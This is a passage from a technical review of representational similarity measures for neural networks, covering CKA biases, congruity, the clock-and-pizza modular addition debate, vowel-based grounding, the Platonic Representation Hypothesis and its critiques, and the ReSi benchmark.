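The results are good evidence that models with a high CKA can give different answers, but much weaker evidence about their strategies. The pattern for difficulty reverses in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. For everyday situations the gap was only 0.007, so the effect is clear in just two of the four subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, which forces successful models to resemble one another, but they acknowledge coming up with this explanation after seeing the result. CKA also depends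 on the inputs, and the hard and easy problems are different sets of inputs. Untrained models even scored higher than trained ones.

The drop after the decision stage is also hard to interpret. Usama and Chang placed the boundary at the first layer where a linear classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The model may settle on an answer at a different layer. They also took all the activations before the model began writing its answer. A language model can do much of its work on a mathematics problem in the text it writes, and these scores do not measure that work. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision.

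Usama and Chang tested whether models share information about their own correctness. They trained a linear classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. The classifier was correct 66 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9 per cent, so the classifier gained only about three percentage points. They describe no map from one model's coordinates to the other's, which this kind of transfer would normally need.

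They then removed the directions that best predicted correctness from each model's activations. This changed 1.5 per cent of the answers, or 5.5 per cent on a larger set of problems, and they infer that the models share this information without using it. They may be right, but the result is little evidence of whether the models use the same strategy. A direction that indicates an easy question would predict a correct answer without helping to produce it. Two models could therefore solve a problem in the same way even if removing that direction affected neither.

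### Comparing sets of variants

Comparing a single pair of representations reveals little about strategy, partly because each strategy can be implemented in many ways. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore compare sets of networks. They call a high-level description of how a network does a task an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation of it. Under their definition of interpretive equivalence, two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. This definition lets them compare two models without first working out what algorithm either one uses.

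Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. In their conference slides, they explain the intuition that if two models share an interpretation, suitable changes to one can make it look like the other. Their procedure, congruity, works as follows.

1. In each model, find components that have no effect on its behaviour in the task.
2. Make two variants of each model by changing some of these components. Call them A and A* for the first model, and B and B* for the second.
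3. Check whether A is closer to its sibling A* than to B. The distance is the error that remains when a linear map predicts one representation from the other, taken in both directions. Score 1 if the sibling is at least as close, and 0 otherwise.
4. Check in the same way whether B is closer to B* than to A.
5. Repeat this n times with new variants and add up all the scores to get s. The congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

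If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, the sibling is closer about half the time in each check, so s/n is about 1 and the congruity is about 1. If the sibling is always closer, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If it is closer 90 per cent of the time, the congruity is 0.2.

Congruity can capture information missing from the original two matrices, because the altered networks produce new activations. But the formula can still mislead. Suppose one model's variants are nearly identical, while the other's are scattered widely around them. The first model's variants are always closest to each other, but the second model's variants are closer to the first model's than to each other. The checks give 1 and 0, so the congruity is 1, even though the two sets are easy to tell apart. A theorem in the paper links the distance check to equivalence, but it makes an exception for cases where one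 model's variants differ greatly from each other.

### Six programs for one task

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four of which start by sorting the list.

- One subtracts neighbouring numbers in the sorted list and checks that all the differences are equal.
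- One sorts in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks that all the results are equal.
- One interleaves the sorted list with its reverse, adds neighbours and checks that all the sums are equal.
- One checks that odd and even numbers alternate in the sorted list.

The remaining two look for repeated values instead of sorting. For example, one replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are the same.

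Sun and Toneva turned each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it. The variants had to keep the program's causal steps but could differ in everything else. They had between two and six layers and between 32 and 2,048 dimensions. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the other two.

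This is the clearest evidence so far that a comparison of representations can distinguish strategies when behaviour is nearly the same. The four programs share only their first step, so the result of 0.43 also suggests that congruity can detect partial overlap. But Sun and Toneva made these variants from the known programs, so the experiment tests only the comparison of variants, not whether one can produce suitable variants of a model whose algorithm is unknown.

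### GPT-2 and Pythia

A test on real language models used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium do this with one circuit, or set of components that work together, and that Pythia models of every size they examined use another.

For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by altering attention heads outside the circuit. They replaced each altered head's output with the output it gives when the two names in the sentence are swapped. They then compared representations on 200 sentences. The average congruity was 0.92 within one family and 0.73 within the other, but 0.13 between the families.

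These results agree with the earlier circuit analyses, but every pair with the same circuit also came from the same family, and models in a family usually share a design and training data. A high congruity within a family could therefore reflect the circuit, the design or the data. Separating these explanations would require two models from one family with different strategies, or two from different families with the same strategy. The experiment with the six programs partly does this because it varied the architecture within each strategy. Some pairs from different families also had a raised congruity, including Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

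It is also unclear how high congruity must be to count as a shared strategy. In a further experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token of ordinary text. The congruity over all tokens was 0.48, higher than the 0.43 between two ways of checking a sorted list.

### What the method must know beforehand

Congruity requires a list of components that can change without affecting the behaviour, but not a description of the algorithm. Sun and Toneva point out that such a list is easier to obtain than a complete circuit. Components can be tested one at a time, without finding the smallest set that produces the behaviour. But if the list wrongly includes a component that matters, the variants no longer share a strategy with the original model.

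According to Sun and Toneva, the level at which congruity compares the models also depends entirely on the choice of changes. Congruity tests for a particular sorting method if the changes preserve every step of that method, but for sorting in general if they preserve only the fact that the network sorts. Sun and Toneva note that there is surprisingly little research on such changes.

The mathematical guarantees are also stronger in one direction than in the other. Let d be the distance between the two models' representations and ε the distance between their sets of implementations. Sun and Toneva prove that

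ε ≥ (d − c)/(L + 1),

where L limits how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the representation, and c allows for differences in output and for representations that are not linearly related to the output. A large enough d therefore rules out equivalence. The upper bound on ε includes d as well, but it also includes κ₁ + κ₂, where κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ among themselves. Even if d is zero, the theorem guarantees very little about strategies that have many dissimilar implementations.

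Both bounds assume that the two models give similar outputs on the task. If the outputs differ greatly, Sun and Toneva treat the models as trivially inequivalent. Congruity is therefore suited to models that do a task about equally well, and it cannot answer the opening question of whether a large difference in behaviour comes from a difference in strategy.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

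Modular addition is a good test of whether knowing all of a network's weights is enough to settle questions about its strategy, because the networks are tiny and several groups have analysed them in detail. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, concluded that similar networks learn two different algorithms for modular addition. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock with 0 at 0 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.

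- The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. This gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them.
- The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle of that line gives 30 degrees, and a network can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication.

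With a single circle, the pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the sums of pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

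Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which cannot multiply the two inputs. They compared the transformers in several ways.

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of changing each input's vector (100% if identical) | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, relative to all variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |
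| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

If a network only averages the two vectors, a small change to either has the same effect on the output, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. In the pizza algorithm, the correct answer's logit also depends on how far apart the two numbers are, because this determines how close the midpoint is to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent, so the evidence for two algorithms looked strong.

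### How the verdict changed

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) described both as versions of a single algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, groups of neurons respond to waves of different frequencies, and each group narrows the answer to a set of candidates. The correct answer is the candidate common to all the groups. Because the modulus, 59, is prime, the sets cannot correspond to exact remainders, so the paper calls the method an approximate version of the theorem. The number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

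That paper still allowed that clocks and pizzas could be different ways of carrying out the same plan. Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the networks also use the same representations. They took networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped all the neurons that share a frequency, and examined each group as a whole. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance before the nonlinear step, and the points formed a disc, as they would if the network averaged the vectors.

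They also explain why. In the first layer, a typical neuron with frequency f computes

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + φ′),

where a and b are the inputs, n is the modulus, and φ and φ′ are learned shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the whole group has only two dimensions and forms a disc. If they vary independently, it has four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Under these assumptions the clock's circle cannot occur in this layer. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were mostly close to equal with either kind of attention. Networks without attention that received the two vectors side by side formed a torus.

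Some differences remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transformer are very close by every measure, but their appendix reports a very strong difference on the symmetry test from 2023, even though that test cannot classify every individual network correctly. They also found that ordinary attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, so a few neurons respond directly to the sum of the inputs, which is a small part of what the clock algorithm requires.

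Not everyone has adopted the revised view. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the clock algorithm.

### The level of description

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues note that earlier researchers used the word for the calculation within one frequency, while they use it for the plan of the whole network. They relate this to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish what a system computes, how it computes it, and the physical means it uses. Whether two models use the same strategy may depend on the level at which they are compared.

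| Level | What one compares | Transformers with constant and ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The answer for every pair of numbers | Same |
| Overall plan | How the network combines its frequencies | Same |
| Representation of one frequency | Disc, torus or circle in the first layer | Same shape, with slight differences in the shifts |
| Response to small changes | Whether the two inputs have equal effects | Different on average |

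Researchers who use a similarity score still have to choose the level at which to compare networks. For an idealised clock and an idealised pizza with one frequency, the scores can be calculated from the formulas. Just after attention, the clock holds the angle of the sum and the pizza holds the midpoint. Over all pairs of inputs, these are uncorrelated, so CKA and mean CCA are both 0. After the pizza's nonlinear step, it too holds the angle of the sum, at a strength that depends on the distance between the inputs. Mean CCA with the clock is now about 0.90, and CKA about 0.81. A researcher who compared the networks at only one of these stages would therefore report that they were unrelated or similar, depending on the stage.

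Adding pairs of coordinates turns the torus into the disc, but no linear map recovers the torus from the disc. Mean CCA between them is 1 and CKA is 0.71. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard both as versions of one solution because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, but under a stricter definition they are different representations.

How a researcher labels the inputs can have a similar effect. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use all frequencies at once, unlike those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this to the choice of basis rather than a different algorithm. Multiplication turns into addition if one replaces each number with an exponent. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

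Which level matters depends on what the comparison is for. The overall plan may be enough to judge whether findings about one network are likely to apply to another, but it is not enough to predict how the networks fail. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

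## How much of the score comes from the inputs and the baseline

An invariance is a property of the formula that turns two representations into a score. The researcher chooses the inputs, which are the rows of both matrices, before applying that formula, so no invariance can make up for a bad choice of inputs. For example, if the two neurons of the original four-input layer are treated as separate networks, their CKA is 0 over all four inputs but 1 over A and D alone, because both neurons are positive for A and negative for D.

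One precaution is to repeat a comparison on several sets of inputs. This can show that a result depends on the inputs, but it can't show which set gives the right answer. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares 23 language models on one set of general text, two of mathematics problems and one of questions that test truthfulness.

### Vowels as an outside standard

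To tell whether a choice of inputs makes a score wrong, we need to know the right answer from another source. Khaous and Wisniewski found such a source in speech. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, track the height and position of the tongue, and they place each vowel on a two-dimensional map. Standard signal processing measures the formants from a recording, so the map may contain errors, but it doesn't depend on what the models under evaluation have learned.

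The study covered 15 languages and 27 representations. For each language, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged a representation over all instances of each vowel, then used RSA to compare the distances between vowels with the distances on the map.

| Representation | Median RSA score with the vowel map |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features, computed without learning | 0.85 |
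| Untrained networks with the same architectures | 0.50 |
| A model trained on images | 0.33 |

An RSA score of 0.50 might look like moderate agreement, but here an untrained network achieves it.

The main comparison, between the first two rows, depended heavily on which vowels were in the set. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets at each of six sizes from the 28 English vowel categories. Two subsets of five categories gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, while the gap being measured was only 0.0545. The number of categories had no measurable effect, since going from five to 28 changed the average gap by 0.005, about its standard error. Restricting the subsets to the spread found in real vowel systems, because random ones can be unrealistic, removed only about a fifth of the variation.

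Scores also depend on how finely a researcher divides the vowels. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03. It also reduced a strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224. In Polish, changing the minimum length of a usable vowel within a range of 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced the spectral features' lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

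Rankings of models were more stable than the gaps between them. All 27 representations ranked in nearly the same order on two random sets of 14 English categories, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.84 among the 16 trained and spectral ones. With sets of five categories, about as many as Spanish has, these correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31. When either the minimum vowel length or the distance formula changed, the new ranking of languages by the size of the gap correlated at only about 0.5 with the old one. A claim that models represent one language better than another therefore needs support from more than one analysis.

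Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what is compared matters more than how it is compared. This holds for the gap, but only partly for the ranking. On the same English data, the RSA and Procrustes distance rankings of the 16 representations had a correlation of 0.64, so switching measures changed the order more than switching between sets of 14 categories did. The subset results also come only from English, because no other language in the sample has enough vowels.

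### When the inputs have a symmetry

A set of inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows how this happens when the inputs are symmetric. Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly around a circle, and a layer has four neurons that compute ReLU(wᵢ·x). The weight vectors wᵢ have length 1 and point 90 degrees apart, with the first at an angle φ. The circle is the same in every direction, so no value of φ is special.

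| Input | Activations when φ = 0° | Activations when φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

A linear readout can recover the input perfectly from both versions. Subtracting each neuron's activity from that of the opposite neuron gives the input's coordinates along two perpendicular directions, which the readout can rotate back. But all four inputs are equally far apart in the first version, while in the second, neighbours are closer together than opposites. CKA between the two versions is 0.82. With eight evenly spaced inputs, RSA gives 0.71.

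This happens because turning the weight vectors rotates the plane of inputs before the ReLU is applied, so the four-dimensional activations are not themselves rotated. CKA and RSA ignore a rotation only if it is a rotation of the activations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a symmetry of the inputs leaves all inner products unchanged only if it acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection.

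The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so φ matters if the task gives the upright position a special meaning. The effect of φ shrinks when more neurons of the same kind cover the circle. As φ varies, the cosine similarity between two inputs can change by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.10 with eight. But training can undo this reduction. In one run, noisy gradient descent lined up 15 neurons along only four directions, and in other runs a penalty on activity left only four neurons active.

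The effect also appeared in networks trained on images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference in their φ grew (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error had no clear relation to φ (correlation 0.03). CKA also varied with rotation angle in three standard image models, though they present this only to show that the effect can occur there. Correcting for the effect would require knowing the symmetry in advance.

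### Unrelated networks with high scores

Too few inputs cause the opposite error, making unrelated networks look alike. CCA gives any two sufficiently wide layers a score of 1, and although CKA avoids that extreme, it has a milder form of the problem. According to an approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) cite in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, two unrelated random representations with P neurons each and N inputs have a linear CKA of about

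P/(P + N + 1).

With 1,000 neurons, this is 0.91 for 100 inputs, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.09 for 10,000.

The bias comes from comparing each input with itself. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) separate these diagonal terms of the sum used to compute CKA from the terms for pairs of different inputs. Each diagonal term multiplies the squared lengths of one input's representations in the two networks, so it is positive even if the networks have nothing in common. The contribution of these terms shrinks only as the number of inputs grows.

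The standard correction sets the diagonals to zero. Let K and L be the two matrices of inner products before centring, K̃ and L̃ the same matrices with zero diagonals, and **1** a column of n ones. The corrected numerator of CKA is

H(K, L) = 1/(n(n − 3)) · [tr(K̃L̃) − 2/(n − 2) · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2))],

where the last two terms do the work of centring. Dividing by √(H(K, K) H(L, L)) gives debiased CKA, which can be negative.

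We can check this by hand by comparing the four-input layer with a copy of itself in which the inputs are in random order. For a third of the orders, the same pairs of inputs are still at opposite corners of the square, and CKA is 1. For the rest, CKA is 0.5, so the average is 0.67. Debiased CKA is 1 and −0.5 in the same cases, so its average is 0.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this chance level. After random shuffling, ordinary CKA averages √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers and n is the number of inputs. In the example, both ratios are 2 and n is 4, so the average is 2/3. Debiased CKA always averages 0 after shuffling, with a typical fluctuation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.71 for four inputs and 0.0014 for 1,024.

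Shuffling is also a useful check on real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. When they shuffled the order of the pictures in the brain data, ordinary CKA hardly changed, so most of the score did not depend on how the brain responded to particular pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the pictures in the correct order, it was slightly positive for brain scans and about zero for magnetic recordings.

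Debiased CKA does not correct for unrecorded neurons, which are mainly a problem in brain recordings. Chun and colleagues show that when a researcher records Q neurons from each of two systems with intrinsic dimension γ, debiased CKA is too low by a factor of about 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. With γ = 101 and Q = 100, two systems that agree perfectly would score about 0.5. They derive an estimator that largely corrects this error too.

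### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Even with unlimited inputs, two untrained networks can score high, because similar pictures tend to produce similar activations whatever the weights are. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of two networks whose weights they had scrambled with noise, but only 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it adapted to new pictures.

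As a remedy, they take each network's input-by-input matrix, subtract the multiple of the raw pictures' similarity matrix that fits it best, and compute CKA on what is left. This reversed the order of the scores, giving 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The example used only 20 pictures, so finite-sample bias may also have inflated the original scores.

In a larger test, they checked whether pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the adjusted CKA picked out all 50 trained pairs, whereas ordinary CKA picked out none or 28 per cent of them, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, both versions failed almost completely. If two networks have both learned to preserve some of the similarity between raw pictures because it is useful, the adjustment also subtracts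 this real agreement.

Shuffled inputs and untrained networks are different baselines. Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks' inputs, so it removes the similarity that comes from the inputs and architecture as well as any that comes from learning. A score can therefore be far above the shuffled baseline even if none of the similarity comes from learning. Only the untrained baseline measures how much similarity the inputs and architecture produce by themselves. Usama and Chang's untrained language models had a higher CKA than trained ones, which shows why this baseline is necessary.

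### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This is the best-known claim based on similarity scores. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as shadows of one underlying world.

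They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised case. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with inner products equal to

log [P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))]

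plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur close together. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions, so a vision model and a language model have the same inner products. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues accept that this may limit convergence. In their tests, more detailed captions did bring the two kinds of model closer.

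Huh and colleagues mainly measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they found its k nearest inputs in each network and calculated the share that the two lists had in common, then averaged over inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks overlapped more with one another. With 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10, better language models also overlapped more with vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and they leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

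### Calibrating the scores against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models would seem to converge even if they did not. Larger models are wider, which raises the chance level of CKA when the number of inputs is fixed. They are also deeper, and because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, a deeper model has more chances of a high score. Khaous and Wisniewski found the second problem in speech, where picking each model's best layer accounted for 46 per cent of the margin over baselines that have only one layer.

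To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and take the maximum again. Repeat this many times, for instance 200.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the maxima exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with the same 1,024 images and captions. The correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) however wide the networks are, so there was little to correct. A version of CKA that counts only close neighbours showed no agreement after calibration, so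 the models seem to agree on which inputs are near each other but not on how near.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours. However, a correlation of 0.45 still indicates some trend, and their procedure does not remove similarity that comes from the inputs.

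### What the replies changed

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, and in such a small collection even the nearest pictures may not be very similar. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million captioned images, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption to others that name the same make. Pairs of models of the same kind still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

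The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues raised k to 1 per cent of the collection. With a million images, the trend for better language models to agree more with vision disappeared at k = 10 and returned at 1 per cent. Even on the original 1,024 images, recent language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not agree more with vision.

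Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern on collections of 256 to 16,384 images. When the collection grew tenfold and k stayed fixed, the overlap fell to about 27 per cent of its earlier value for a typical vision–language pair, 62 per cent for two vision models and 98 per cent for two copies of a language model with different starting weights. They stress that keeping k fixed as the collection grows means comparing the models at a finer scale, so a falling score does not mean that the coarse agreement was false.

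They object to how Gröger and colleagues calibrate the maximum over layers. The layer with the highest chance level determines the threshold τ, but it may not be the layer with the best score. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the order reverses. If the larger model's best layer had a chance level of only 0.10, calibrating that layer alone would have given 0.28 and preserved the order.

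Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The trends below are rank correlations between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, in the middle or at the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall shape remains an open question. This is a fair reading, but their results also warrant caution. They had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but the trend came out at −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend.

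The trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping for BLOOMZ and used the middle layer, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. The trend in neighbour overlap had remained after calibration against chance, so a conclusion that holds after calibration can evidently still depend on earlier choices.

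The evidence so far supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that vision and language models agree well above chance on which inputs are broadly alike. It does not show that they agree in fine detail, and whether agreement grows with scale depends on the models, the layers and the preparation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the original argument's further inference that models with similar representations all represent a single reality. Two models could share an internal structure that does not determine what it represents, and the paper suggests that a stronger hypothesis would have to take into account how models use their representations in tasks.

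## How to test a measure and state what it ignores

A measure can score above every chance baseline on several sets of inputs and still miss the difference a researcher cares about. Testing whether it detects that difference requires representations whose similarity is known from another source. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to get them. In grounding by prediction, researchers compare the scores with differences in the networks' behavior. In grounding by design, they deliberately create groups of networks that differ from one another, then check whether scores are higher within groups than between them. The layer-matching check that made CKA popular was an early example of grounding by design.

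### Deleting directions from BERT

Grounding by prediction goes back to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021), which borrowed two terms from statistics. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it ignores changes that don't. One of the paper's tests used BERT, an early transformer language model.

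1. Take ten BERT models that differ only in their random starting point, and record one layer of 768 neurons in each.
2. Delete the smallest principal components of each representation, at 14 levels that run from none to all but one. This gives 140 representations.
3. For each, train a linear readout to tell positive from negative film reviews, and note its accuracy.
4. Take the most accurate representation as the reference. For each of the others, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
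5. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

They did this for each of the last five layers and averaged the results. Other tests followed the same recipe but varied something else.

| What varies | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point and deleted components | Readout of sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
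| Starting point and depth of layer | Readout of sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading shared words | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random seeds in both stages of training | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Random seeds in both stages of training | Accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

CKA comes last in the first row and first in the second, so even within one study and one model family, the ranking of measures depends on the kind of difference. Its deletion result is as expected from its weighting by variance. Ding and colleagues measured how many components of the last layer they had to delete before the distance exceeded that between two BERT models with different starting points. For CKA they had to delete 97 per cent, by which point the readout's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, with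 chance at 50 per cent. For Procrustes distance they had to delete about 85 per cent (accuracy 70 per cent), and for projection-weighted CCA about 55 per cent (accuracy 75 per cent).

Projection-weighted CCA had the opposite fault. It placed the seventh layers of two BERT models further apart than the seventh layer of one model was from any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues first treated this as poor specificity, but some of the measure's sensitivity to random seeds reflected real differences in behaviour. The 100 models in the third row of the table differed only in the random seed used in fine-tuning, yet their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. The measure's scores correlated with these differences in accuracy to some extent, even though the scores were computed from ordinary sentences and not from the misleading ones.

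Every measure nearly fails on the last two rows, which Ding and colleagues offered as a challenge for later work. They also didn't expect any correlation to reach 1, because a distance has to reflect every way two networks differ and a single accuracy reflects only one. Accuracy is also a crude target, since equally accurate networks can be wrong about different sentences.

### The ReSi benchmark

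ReSi addresses that weakness by also comparing networks input by input. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests check a measure's scores against the networks' predictions, each using ten networks that differ only in their random seed. One test correlates the scores with differences in accuracy, and the other with differences in the probabilities the networks give to each answer.

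The other four use design. Three of them compare groups of five networks, which Klabunde and colleagues trained in one of these ways:

- with true labels, or with some or all of the labels randomised
- with a planted clue that gives away the label always, sometimes or never
- with more or less artificial variation in the training examples.

The last test checks whether layers of one network become less similar as the distance between them grows.

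The results below are for BERT on film reviews. Jaccard similarity is a variant of nearest-neighbour overlap. The three group tests report the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair within a group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The other tests report rank correlations, with the sign set so that higher is better.

| Test | Projection-weighted CCA | Procrustes | CKA | Jaccard |
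|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| Difference in output probabilities | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Randomised labels | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Planted clue | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Variation in training examples | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

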